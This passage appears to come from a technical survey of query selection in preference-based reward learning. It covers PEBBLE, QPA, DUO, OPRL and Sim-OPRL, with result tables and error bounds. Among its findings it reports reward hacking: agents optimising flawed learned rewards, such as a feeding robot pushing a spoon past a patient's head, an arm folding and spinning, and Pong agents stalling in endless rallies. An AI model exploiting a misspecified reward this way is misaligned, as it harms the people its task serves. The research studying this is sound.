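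In 2026, two labellers worked through the same 600 comparisons and could skip any that were unclear. Both skipped 172 of them, and only one skipped another 38, so at least one labeller skipped 35% of the comparisons. Some clips contained hallucinations, meaning images that the model had garbled, but others were just hard to judge, such as a car returning to the road against a car leaving it. The more complex version of the game, with potholes and other cars, produced more hallucinations and more skipped comparisons.

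When both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of the comparisons in which at least one car did something unsafe and on 23% of those in which both cars stayed on the road. The higher rate may not be due to poor video, since people could well disagree as often about real recordings of two acceptable drives. The study did not include any such recordings.

The agent could learn to drive without sharp images from the dynamics model. When the researchers cut the model's training data from 600 recorded episodes to 25, it could barely depict a turn, but the agent still drove fairly well after a new round of driving and labelling. With only 10 episodes, the agent did not drive well. The recordings included deliberate trips off the road, which stood in for past failures or controlled accidents. The method therefore causes no new accidents during training, but it depends on data from earlier ones.

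### Convincing video and correct video

Video models have grown much larger since 2022. Rahtz and colleagues' dynamics model had 50 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) uses a video generator with 2 billion to simulate what a robot would do. Better pictures make questions easier to answer, but they can also hide errors. A labeller who sees a blurred apple vanish can tell that something is wrong. But if the model shows a robot gripping a cup that it would in fact have knocked over, the clip looks fine and the labeller approves it.

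*WorldReward* (2026) separates these two qualities. The study compared automatic scoring models with human judgements of generated video on three criteria: whether the scene followed the commanded actions, how it looked and how natural the motion was. Scoring models built for ordinary images and video picked up visual quality but did not assess whether the video followed the commands. A labeller who sees only the clip has much the same limitation, because spotting a wrong response to the steering requires knowing how the wheel was turned. Kazantzidis and colleagues' labelling screen did show the steering, gas and brake values beside each frame, but their purpose was to help the labeller work out whether the car had moved.

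Searching for high or low predicted reward makes such errors more likely, because it steers the model towards situations that its recordings may not cover. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in agents that train inside a video model. If the model stays fixed while the agent changes, it fails most often in the states that the changed agent visits. One system in the survey adds the updated agent's rollouts to the model's training data. Methods for learning from logged data often instead penalise trajectories where the model is likely to be wrong.

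*Trusting Imagined Futures* measures the gap directly. For each recorded robot execution, it generates an imagined video from the same first image and the same actions, so the two should show the same events. A program predicts a reward from the imagined video, and that prediction can be audited against the recording. The method then uses the imagined videos only to choose the best candidates for training, and copies the actions from the real executions. No people rate the videos. With paired clips like these, researchers could also ask labellers about both versions and count how often the imagined one changes their answer, which none of the ReQueST studies did.

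## Choosing among trajectories the agent has already produced

In the standard procedure for training neural-network reward models, an agent learns a task by trial and error, and people compare short recordings of its attempts. Because the clips record what the agent did rather than trajectories the program constructed, they cannot contain hallucinated apples or impossible jumps. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work for Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

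### Recording, comparing and retraining

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts in its environment while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward. The second cuts recordings of the agent's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and sends pairs of clips to a labeller to compare. The third retrains the reward model on all the labeller's answers so far. As the agent improves, the clips show better behaviour.

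The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. To choose which pairs of clips to show the labeller, the program draws ten times as many random pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the networks' predictions vary most. If the three networks predict a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the labeller picks clip A, the variance is about 0.11. If all three predict 50%, the variance is zero, even though the average prediction is the same. Selecting by ensemble disagreement therefore avoids the near-identical clips that volume removal favours.

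The program cannot reset the environment to a chosen state, so the two clips usually start from different situations. Labellers had instructions to ignore how the agent got there and judge only what happens in the clip. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the program discarded the "can't tell" answers.

Christiano and colleagues also changed the response model by assuming that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time. In the earlier example of the extreme driving pair, the program assigned a probability of 99.8% to the wrong weighting after one unexpected answer. With the 10% assumption, it would assign 95%.

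In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with human labels, contractors made 700 comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game, at three to five seconds each. This took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time. In the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as a simulated user's to equally efficient, except in one task where they were better. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run.

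### Does disagreement pick better questions?

Christiano and colleagues tested the selection rule with a simulated user by choosing pairs at random instead. In some tasks, selection by disagreement led to worse performance than random selection. They called the method a crude approximation and suggested that a better score would measure how much an answer is expected to improve the agent.

Later results, also with simulated users, are mixed. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, compared random pairs with uncertain pairs, which had either high disagreement or a predicted answer close to 50:50. Both kinds of uncertain pair beat random ones for a four-legged robot learning to walk, but not for two simpler robots. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement throughout, on the grounds that it reliably produced the best policies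 of the sampling methods considered.

The 50:50 rule, which PEBBLE uses by default, gives the top score to a pair of identical clips, as volume removal does. A person has to guess which of two nearly identical clips earned slightly more reward, but a simulated user can compute it, so using a simulated user also hides this drawback.

The effect was clearer in another of the 2017 tests, where the program collected all its comparisons at the start of training and the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Labellers would have seen those rallies in comparisons made later in training. The timing of the clips mattered at least as much as how the program ranked them.

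### Early clips that all look equally bad

An untrained agent acts at random, so the labeller's first comparisons are between clips of robots twitching on the floor. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their robot comparisons, about 175 of 700, from an untrained policy. In a task where a pendulum should point upwards, they warned labellers to expect many ties when it had already fallen and many "can't tell" answers when it had left the screen.

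Such questions, like other near-ties, are hard for a person to answer and provide little information. Choosing pairs carefully can't help much when no clip in the buffer shows anything close to success.

Lee and colleagues dealt with this by letting the agent practise before anyone judged it. For the first 10,000 steps, it earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

r = log(distance from this state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far).

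A state in a crowded region receives little reward, and doubling the distance adds about 0.69 to the reward. The agent learns to move in many different ways without being told the task, so the first clips are more varied and coherent. In the four-legged walking task, this practice improved both the speed of learning and the final result. It doesn't ensure that any clip resembles the task, because the agent is rewarded for novelty whether it somersaults or steps.

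PEBBLE's other main change was to reuse the agent's past behaviour. It stores this behaviour in a replay buffer and recomputes the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. Christiano and colleagues had trained the agent only on its latest behaviour, which wastes a lot of data. With 1,400 answers from a simulated user, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. The 2017 method, reimplemented with a newer learning algorithm and given up to 2,100 answers, did worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

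The researchers also answered questions themselves, for at most an hour per task. With 200 answers they taught the four-legged robot to wave a front leg, and with 50 they taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. They used another 200 to correct a walking robot that had learned to hop on one leg when trained on the benchmark's own reward. They didn't use human labels to compare ways of selecting queries.

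### Uncertain clips from policies the agent has abandoned

When queries come from the replay buffer, they can again be irrelevant to what the agent does now. Suppose a robot spent its first hour thrashing on its back and now staggers along upright. The reward networks may disagree most about which kind of thrashing is better, since nobody has asked about it. An answer would settle that disagreement and make the reward model more accurate on average over the buffer, but the robot no longer thrashes. It next needs feedback on whether to lengthen its stride or straighten its back.

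*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) named this problem and demonstrated it in a small navigation task. An agent had to cross a square map from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving at most one unit in each direction per step. A simulated user answered eight questions about five-step clips. Most of the clips that PEBBLE chose, whether at random or by disagreement, lay away from where the current policy went. When the questions covered only recent clips, the agent learned significantly faster.

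In three walking and running tasks, Hu and colleagues measured how likely the current policy was to take the actions shown in the queried clips. The likelihood was low for the clips PEBBLE selected. Selecting only from recent clips, with no other change, raised the likelihood substantially and greatly improved performance.

They give a short mathematical argument for this. Suppose the learned reward is off by ε on average over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and the agent's estimate of its own long-term reward adds a further error of α. Then the total error in that estimate, averaged over the same states and actions, is at most

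ε / (1 − γ) + α,

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, an average reward error of 0.01 can grow to an error of 1 in the long-term value. Errors in places the policy never visits do not enter the formula at all. However, the bound covers only how well the agent can judge what it already does. To improve, it must also judge actions that it rarely takes, and there the formula promises nothing.

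The full method, QPA, keeps a separate buffer of only the latest trajectories, usually ten, while PEBBLE drew its queries from a buffer of 100. It picks pairs from the recent buffer at random, with a single reward network and no measure of uncertainty. It also draws half of the agent's training data from that buffer, and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs that keep the original label.

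The table gives the average final results over five runs with a simulated user. The first four rows are task scores, and the last two are success rates. SURF extends PEBBLE by using the reward model's confident predictions to label more pairs.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
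| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA did best in every row, but the runs varied widely. In four-legged walking, the standard deviation was about 300 points for both PEBBLE and QPA, larger than the gap between them. The differences in the drawer and door tasks are also small relative to the spread. The two-legged result is more convincing, with a gap of 414 points and standard deviations of 163 and 133. QPA changes three things at once, so recent clips alone contribute less than the gains shown in the table.

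One objection to querying only recent behaviour is that if the agent is stuck in a bad habit, people will only be asked about that habit. Hu and colleagues tested this by drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer, and performance fell. They argue that old clips show better behaviour only by luck, so it is more efficient to let the learning algorithm explore and to ask people about what it finds. QPA did worse when they removed the part of the algorithm that encourages exploration. The recent buffer can also be too small, because clips from the last few attempts tend to look alike.

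Two people provided the only human labels, 100 for each method, all for the cheetah robot. QPA again learned better than PEBBLE. Agents trained on the human answers also ran more naturally than those trained on the simulated user's answers, which came from a reward based only on forward speed. That reward scores a cheetah that slides forward lying down higher than one that stands still, and agents trained on it sometimes rolled over.

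### Relevant, uncertain and varied

QPA does not use uncertainty, and it treats a clip as relevant only if it is recent. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines relevance with uncertainty and variety, and measures relevance more directly. For each stored trajectory, the program adds up the log probabilities that the current policy assigns to the recorded actions. It then samples only from trajectories whose totals are above average, in proportion to how many standard deviations above it they are. If the average is −100 and the standard deviation is 20, a trajectory at −60 is twice as likely to be sampled as one at −80, and one at −110 is never sampled. An old trajectory can therefore still be sampled if the current policy is likely to take the same actions.

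The program cuts the sampled trajectories into clips and pairs them at random. It discards every pair on which all the reward networks favour the same clip, and ranks the rest by the gap between the networks' highest and lowest predictions. For example, it would discard a pair if the networks gave clip A a 60%, 70% and 95% chance of being preferred, but keep one with predictions of 10%, 50% and 90%, which has a gap of 80 percentage points. Like variance, this gap does not favour pairs that are inherently close to 50:50, which Feng and colleagues want to avoid showing the labeller.

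Finally, the program removes near-duplicates. It represents each pair by the difference in predicted reward at every time step, groups similar pairs into clusters, and queries the pair nearest the centre of each cluster. Unlike Bıyık and Sadigh's batch methods, it doesn't need hand-designed features to group the pairs. But the representation depends on the current reward model, so two pairs that look quite different to a person may get the same predicted differences if the model hasn't yet learned what distinguishes them.

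Feng and colleagues tested DUO with simulated users in three locomotion and four manipulation tasks, against PEBBLE, SURF, QPA and two other extensions of PEBBLE called RUNE and MRN. DUO reached the best final performance in five of the seven tasks. QPA did slightly better with the running cheetah. All the methods ended up about equal at opening a door, but DUO needed only about 2,760 queries for that task, while the others used nearly their whole budget (the paper gives this as 4,000 in one place and 5,000 in another). In four-legged walking, DUO performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

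Part of DUO's improvement came from timing. DUO drops near-duplicates, so it asks fewer questions in each session and spreads its budget over more of the agent's training. When the researchers gave the other methods a similarly long schedule in the four-legged task, all of them improved, though DUO stayed ahead. This agrees with the 2017 Pong result, since later questions concern behaviour that didn't exist earlier.

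When simulated users made various kinds of errors, DUO still did better than almost all the other methods, but it did slightly worse than QPA when some answers were simply wrong. In the human test, one person already familiar with the task answered 150 questions for each of DUO and PEBBLE to teach the four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The agent trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand. The ten evaluations show that the DUO agent had learned the task reliably, but not how often another person or training run would give the same result.

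### Features that vary together

All these methods assume that the pool contains clips whose comparison would correct the reward model. Sometimes it doesn't. Take a pool of driving clips in which ten metres of extra progress always cost exactly one metre of clearance. The feature difference between any two clips is then (d, −d), and the reward difference is

ω₁d − ω₂d = (ω₁ − ω₂)d.

The hurried passenger, with weights (3, 1), gets a difference of 2d. So does a reckless passenger with weights (2, 0), who doesn't care about clearance. The two give each answer with the same probability for every pair in the pool, so no acquisition function can select a question that tells them apart. But a car optimised for the reckless passenger would incur no penalty for scraping past other vehicles. Separating the two passengers requires a clip that breaks the pattern. If clip A has three metres more clearance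 than clip B and equal progress, the hurried passenger picks it 95% of the time and the reckless one 50%. Such a clip has to come from new behaviour or from an environment designed to separate the features, as in CRED.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this kind of failure in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*). They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded it with varying amounts of random action, producing results that ranged from neat feeding to spilled food. A simulated user compared the recordings, and a neural network learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons. On pairs from recordings it had never seen, the network predicted the better one 97.6% of the time.

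The researchers then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward, with results averaged over three runs.

| Policy trained on | Score under the learned reward | Score under the true reward | Successful feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 277 | −27 | 60% |
| True reward | 124 | 129 | 99% |

The new policy scored more than twice as high as the good one under the learned reward, so the optimisation had worked and the reward was wrong. In nearly all the recordings the spoon approached from the front, where moving it closer to the mouth also moves it towards the back of the head. The network had learned the signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. It therefore treated a spoon ten centimetres behind the mouth, at −10, as closer than one at the mouth, at zero.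 As a result, the robot learned to push the spoon towards the patient's head and even past it.

More questions about the same recordings would hardly have helped. The simulated user had probably compared every pair in the pool, because 324 trajectories can form 52,326 pairs. Several networks trained on these answers could all have learned the signed distance, so disagreement among them might not have revealed the problem either. A few recordings may have gone past the mouth, and giving them more weight could have helped a little, but the main remedy is different recordings.

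The same thing happened in two other tasks. A robot arm meant to reach a target learned to fold up and spin, because fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings. It succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward was 96.6% accurate on test pairs of this varied kind and correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but the recordings had not included a folded arm spinning that fast. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the arm's performance. It could not fix the feeding robot, because that robot's error involved the position of the spoon, which the reward does depend on.

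High accuracy on recorded pairs is therefore a poor guide to what an optimised agent will do. Tien and colleagues also tested a simulated user who skipped every pair in which both trajectories were poor. The reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as before, but the resulting policy was far worse. This weakens the case for leaving out early clips, which are tedious to compare and often look equally bad. If the reward model learns nothing about bad behaviour, optimising against it can produce an agent that behaves badly.

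### What it costs to let the agent act

These failures involved a fixed pool of trajectories, but an agent that keeps acting changes its pool. If the feeding robot had sent new clips to a labeller during training, one would eventually have shown the spoon behind the patient's head, and the labeller could have rejected it. Asking about recent clips, as QPA does, makes a prompt correction likely. ReQueST's reward-maximising queries can also expose such mistakes for correction, without any action in the real environment, provided that its dynamics model can simulate them.

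Real clips show motion that is possible in the environment, and they need no dynamics model. Choosing among them takes far less computation than the searches that needed minutes per query. People also judge them quickly, at least once the agent has begun to do something recognisable.

Most of the time and risk lies in producing the trajectories. The locomotion agents in the DUO experiments trained for a million steps, which would take a physical robot about 14 hours at 20 steps per second, without counting resets and repairs. Almost all of the experiments above took place in simulators or games, where a fall does no damage. A real feeding robot would have to push a spoon past someone's face before a labeller could mark the movement as wrong.

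## Logged trajectories against simulated rollouts in offline data

A hospital cannot let an untrained agent experiment on patients, but it may have records of thousands of past treatments, and doctors who can judge which of two treatments was better. In this offline setting, the program has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot act in the environment to collect more, but a person can still answer queries about which of two trajectories is better. The program then learns a policy by offline reinforcement learning, which uses only the recordings.

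The program can ask about the recorded trajectories, or it can train a dynamics model on them and ask about rollouts from that model. Researchers have compared the two directly, though almost entirely with simulated users.

### Questions about recorded snippets

Querying preferences over recorded trajectories is the simpler option. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) introduces OPRL, a method that does this. OPRL cuts the recordings into short snippets, pairs them at random and selects the pair with the best score for a preference query. After the last answer, it labels every recorded step with the learned reward, and an offline algorithm trains a policy on the labelled recordings.

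The researchers tried two ways of representing uncertainty about the reward. One was an ensemble, by default of seven networks with different starting values. The other was dropout, which trains a single network and switches off a random part of its last layer on each pass, so that 30 passes give 30 slightly different predictions. They combined each with two acquisition functions, information gain and a simple form of disagreement,

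p(1 − p),

where p is the share of predictions that favour clip A. If five of seven networks favour A, the score is about 0.20.

This form of disagreement counts votes and ignores how confident each network is. Suppose four networks give A a 51% chance and three give it 49%. The score is 0.245, the highest that seven networks can produce, although the answer would provide almost no information. The score can therefore favour pairs of near-identical clips, whereas the variance of the predicted probabilities would not.

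### Benchmarks that barely need a reward

Before comparing these methods, Shin and colleagues checked whether the usual test tasks need a learned reward at all. They took 17 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning, replaced every reward with zero or with the average reward, and trained policies using advantage-weighted regression. If these policies do as well as one trained on the true reward, the task is a poor test of how well a program has learned the reward.

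The researchers compared policies trained on the true reward with uninformed policies, which were either trained on a constant reward or acted at random. For each task, they calculated the loss from not using the true reward by dividing the best uninformed policy's shortfall by the worst one's. The loss reached 20% in only five of the 17 tasks. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, a policy trained on a constant reward scored 1,193, slightly higher than the 1,152 scored by the policy trained on the true reward.

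The algorithm itself explains much of this. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, and gives each action a weight of

exp(advantage / β),

where the advantage is how much better the outcome was than expected and β is a constant. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is one, so the policy simply copies the recordings. Copying an expert produces expert behaviour, whatever the reward. A constant reward can also contain a hint. If an episode ends when the robot falls, longer episodes collect more of a positive constant, so the algorithm learns to stay upright.

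The five remaining tasks are two mazes, a traffic-merging problem, a simulated cheetah recorded while it moved at random, and a robot arm in a kitchen. The last two are much less convincing than the others, because the cheetah task only just reaches the threshold and the kitchen scores for the true reward and the zero reward are the same when rounded to one decimal place. The mazes and the traffic task show losses of 58% to 87%.

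### Random questions were hard to beat

The table shows the final policies' scores on these five tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. A simulated user answered every question without error.

| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
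| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| Cheetah | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Traffic merging | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

The small maze took about 10 answers and the medium one about 15, while the cheetah task took about 200. Shin and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement is the best choice and that it beats random pairs in all five tasks, but in their own figures it beats them in four and does clearly worse in traffic merging.

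Each figure is also an average of only three runs. When the researchers gave the highest and lowest runs less weight, the advantage of disagreement over random pairs shrank from 15 points to less than one in the medium maze, and from 18 to 2 in the cheetah task. Dropout usually did worse than random pairs, but it did better than ensembles when the researchers switched to conservative Q-learning, another offline algorithm, so the best way to choose questions may depend on how the policy learns afterwards.

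The results are more impressive on tasks that nobody had recorded. In one, the recordings showed a point moving between random places in an open maze, and one of the researchers answered questions to teach it to circle the maze counter-clockwise. No recording contained a complete circuit, but the learned policy circled indefinitely. The algorithm had joined pieces of different trajectories, so a log can be useful without a single good trajectory if it contains the parts of one. Another task used 1,000 random recordings of a cart carrying a pole. The learned policy kept the pole balanced and in view for an average of 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings.

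In a pilot study, six other people all taught the circling behaviour successfully. In the medium maze, the best version of OPRL scored 123 with their answers, compared with 135 with the true reward. But each person answered 100 random questions, and the program then selected from those pairs. The study therefore shows that people can label recorded snippets well enough, but not how they handle the questions that the program would choose to ask.

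### Candidate pairs from a planner

A program that already plans with a dynamics model can generate candidate pairs with almost no extra computation. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called MoP-RL. Its planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and keeps those with the highest predicted reward. It then samples new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process. Each round produces imagined trajectories that the program can show to a labeller.

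By the last round, the trajectories are nearly alike, and a person would struggle to choose between them. The program therefore keeps some of the rejected trajectories from earlier rounds and selects pairs from the whole collection by information gain. The search also exposes mistakes in the learned reward early, as ReQueST's reward-maximising queries do, but the labeller makes one comparison per pair instead of labelling every step.

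Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, which asks about the agent's real behaviour. With 60 answers each in a simple maze, MoP-RL reached a success rate of 100% after 30 training episodes, and PEBBLE after 200. However, MoP-RL had first used 1,000 trajectories to learn the dynamics, while PEBBLE's initial exploration took 150. In total, MoP-RL needed about three times as much interaction to learn for one user. Learning the model saves interaction in this maze only if the robot reuses it for several users, as the researchers suggest. In a version of the maze with images, MoP-RL used less interaction in total and succeeded in 25% of trials, while PEBBLE never succeeded.

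The two methods also train their agents differently, so these results do not show that imagined pairs make better queries than real ones. The simulated user made no mistakes and skipped any pair with a small difference in true reward, but never skipped one because the rollout looked wrong. MoP-RL's agent also keeps acting in the environment, so the method is not offline.

### Rollouts of policies that might be optimal

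Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed that last step. Their method, Sim-OPRL, learns everything about the environment from the recordings and shows the labeller only simulated rollouts. It works as follows:

1. Train five dynamics models on different random samples of the recordings. Their average prediction serves as the simulator, and the largest disagreement between any two measures how unreliable it is for a given state and action.
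2. Train five reward networks on the answers so far. Each represents a reward that the labeller might plausibly have.
3. For each reward network, find the policy that does best in the simulator, with a penalty for going where the dynamics models disagree.
4. Run each of these policies ten times in the simulator. Among pairs of rollouts from different policies, choose the one on which the reward networks disagree most about the labeller's answer.
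5. Ask the labeller, retrain the reward networks and return to step 3.

Asking about behaviour that is optimal under some plausible reward is the idea that Katz and colleagues used for driving. The new element is the penalty, which researchers call pessimism. For each step, the policies in step 3 maximise

predicted reward − λ_T × disagreement between dynamics models,

where λ_T sets the degree of caution. Suppose a route through an area with few recordings has a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 10, while a familiar route has a reward of 6 and a disagreement of 1. With λ_T = 0.5, the totals are 5 and 5.5, so the policy takes the familiar route. Unlike ReQueST's λ, which penalises improbable trajectories, this penalty depends on where the models are unreliable. An unusual event can appear in a rollout if the recordings contain enough examples to predict it.

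After the questions are finished, the program adds a penalty for disagreement about the reward when it trains the final policy. It is therefore optimistic about uncertain rewards when asking questions, because those are worth asking about, and pessimistic about them when acting.

Caution can also lead to a worse choice. In an example by Pace and colleagues, one action succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%. The model estimates 50% for both, but its estimate for the better action is much less certain, so its worst-case estimates are 10% for that action and 40% for the other. The pessimistic policy picks the worse action even when it has the true reward. More preference answers can't correct this, because the error is in the model's estimate of the dynamics.

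### Coverage and the two error bounds

The usual theoretical measure of how well recordings cover good behaviour is a concentrability coefficient. For each combination of state and action, it takes the ratio of how often the combination occurs under the best policy to how often it occurs in the recordings. If the best driver spends 20% of the time overtaking and the recorded drivers spend 2%, the ratio is 10. If the recordings never show an overtake, it is infinite. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios, and a value near 1 means good coverage.

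Pace and colleagues use two quantities related to this one. C_T compares the dynamics model's errors along the best policy's trajectories with its errors on the recordings, and is never larger than the ratio just described. C_R compares how uncertain the program is about comparisons that involve the best policy's trajectories with how uncertain it is about pairs from the log. They prove that, with high probability, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most

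pool selection: H R_max C_T √(k_T / N_o) + 2 α κ C_R √(k_R / N_p)

simulated rollouts: H R_max C_T √(k_T / N_o) + 2 κ √(k_R / N_p).

Here H is the number of steps in a trajectory, R_max is the highest possible reward, N_o is the number of recorded steps and N_p is the number of answers. The terms k_T and k_R depend mainly on how complex the dynamics and reward models are. The factor α is 1 if the program picks logged pairs at random, and at most 1 if it picks the most uncertain ones.

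The left-hand terms are identical because both methods learn the dynamics from the same recordings, but C_R disappears for simulated rollouts. Suppose the reward networks' predictions differ by 0.4 on average for comparisons involving the best trajectories, but by only 0.1 for logged pairs. C_R is then 4. Because the error falls with the square root of the number of answers, random logged pairs need 16 times as many answers as simulated rollouts to reach an equally low bound. If the program instead picks logged pairs with an average uncertainty of 0.2, α is one half and it needs four times as many answers as with simulated rollouts.

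C_R disappears because the rollouts come from policies that might be the best in the pessimistic simulator, so the queries concern the behaviour that matters. But if the logged trajectories leave out a good treatment, the rollouts probably will too.

The dynamics error also affects how many questions the program has to ask. If it causes a shortfall of ε_T by itself and the target is a total shortfall of ε, the number of answers needed is proportional to

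1 / (ε − ε_T)².

With a target of 20 points and a dynamics error of 5, the denominator is (20 − 5)² = 225. With a dynamics error of 15, it is (20 − 15)² = 25, so the program needs nine times as many answers. Better recordings can therefore save a labeller's time by reducing the dynamics error.

Comparing the bounds has several weaknesses. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error in practice. Both bounds also contain κ, which measures how flat the Bradley–Terry curve becomes for large reward differences and grows roughly exponentially with R_max. It is about 57 if rewards range from 0 to 4, and about 22,000 if they range from 0 to 10. In the proof for pool selection, α is at most 1 because the selected pairs are more uncertain than the average pair in the log. They are more uncertain when the program selects them, but may no longer be once the labeller has answered.

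More recent theory also weakens the case against logged pairs. Pace and colleagues warn that C_R can be very large because a preference depends on a whole trajectory. Suppose the best policy takes one particular action at each of 20 steps, and the recorded policy takes that action half the time. The best complete trajectory is then about a million times rarer in the recordings, but each individual action is only half as common. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that the second ratio can be enough. Their algorithm learns a reward for each step from comparisons of whole trajectories, and its error is of the order

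H² √(C / n),

where n is the number of labelled examples and C is the largest ratio for single states and actions. In this example, C could be as low as 2.

This result requires labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model and a total reward that is the sum of the rewards at each step. Ren and Xie also consider a case without such a sum. They show that if both the labels and the goal depend on whether every step succeeded, the number of trajectories an offline method needs may double with each extra step. Where the sum is a reasonable assumption, step-by-step coverage may suffice for logged comparisons, and Sim-OPRL needs similar coverage anyway to learn its dynamics.

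### How many answers each method needed

Pace and colleagues counted the answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible policy on a 0-to-100 scale. The figures are averages of six runs. The right-hand column is for PbOP, an online method that collects rollouts in the real environment, shows them to the labeller, and uses them to improve its dynamics model.

| Task | Pool, random | Pool, most uncertain | Sim-OPRL | PbOP (online) |
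|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| FourRooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | Target not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Simulated rollouts needed the fewest answers of the offline methods in every task. They needed 87% fewer than uncertain logged pairs in Star MDP, 65% fewer in the sepsis simulation, and between 23% and 30% fewer in the other three tasks.

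Star MDP is a toy problem with five states and three-step trajectories. The researchers chose its 40 recorded trajectories so that every one passes through a bad state. Comparing two of them therefore reveals little about how bad that state is. A simulated rollout can avoid the state, so a single comparison is enough to show how bad it is. The example shows how a simulator can separate things that always occur together in a log, but it doesn't show how often real logs have this problem.

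The sepsis result matters more. The simulated patients have 1,440 possible states, based on measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and glucose. At each of 20 steps, a policy decides whether to give antibiotics, drugs that adjust blood pressure, and ventilation. The recordings cover 10,000 patients treated by a nearly optimal policy with some random actions. PbOP needed only a third as many answers as Sim-OPRL, which shows how many extra answers Sim-OPRL still needs because it relies on learned dynamics. But in a real hospital, PbOP would have to try its uncertain treatments on patients.

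The advantage of simulated rollouts over logged trajectories can depend on how many questions the labeller answers. After 30 answers on the HalfCheetah dataset, Sim-OPRL, which asks about simulated rollouts, scored 49, and asking about uncertain logged pairs scored 47, a difference well within the margin of error.

In Star MDP, Sim-OPRL did worse without pessimism in the final policy. It also did worse without pessimism in the rollouts shown to the labeller, because it then wastes questions on places where its predictions are unreliable. Results were also worse when it chose any two plausible policies instead of the pair whose comparison was most uncertain, so the rollouts alone don't account for the method's success.

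With fewer recordings, both methods needed more answers, as the theory predicts. On HalfCheetah, both needed fewer answers when the recordings were better. Sim-OPRL needed 50 with random recordings, 36 with recordings of a mediocre policy and 30 when these were mixed with expert ones, while using uncertain logged pairs took 71, 49 and 45. Perfect recordings were not ideal in Star MDP because they all showed the same sequence of states and actions, which left nothing to compare.

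The HalfCheetah trend may also arise partly because a policy trained on better recordings needs less information about the reward, and therefore fewer answers. In Shin and colleagues' check of the benchmarks, trivial rewards lowered performance by only 2.5% on the mediocre recordings and 11% on the mixed ones. This explanation remains a guess because the two studies trained their policies with different algorithms.

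### Two changes in one comparison

Sim-OPRL differs from OPRL in both the source of its trajectories and how it selects queries. OPRL selects pairs whose answer is uncertain, even if they show behaviour that no sensible policy would choose, while Sim-OPRL uses only pairs from policies that might be optimal. The table above therefore can't show how much of the reduction in queries comes from simulation and how much from more relevant queries.

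The methods also searched different numbers of candidates. To save computation, Pace and colleagues let OPRL choose each question from only 45 logged pairs. Sim-OPRL ran five policies ten times each, which gives up to 1,000 pairs of rollouts from different policies. The gap might have been narrower if OPRL had searched more of the log. However, Sim-OPRL must update five policies after each batch of answers, which takes much more computation than scoring a few more logged trajectories.

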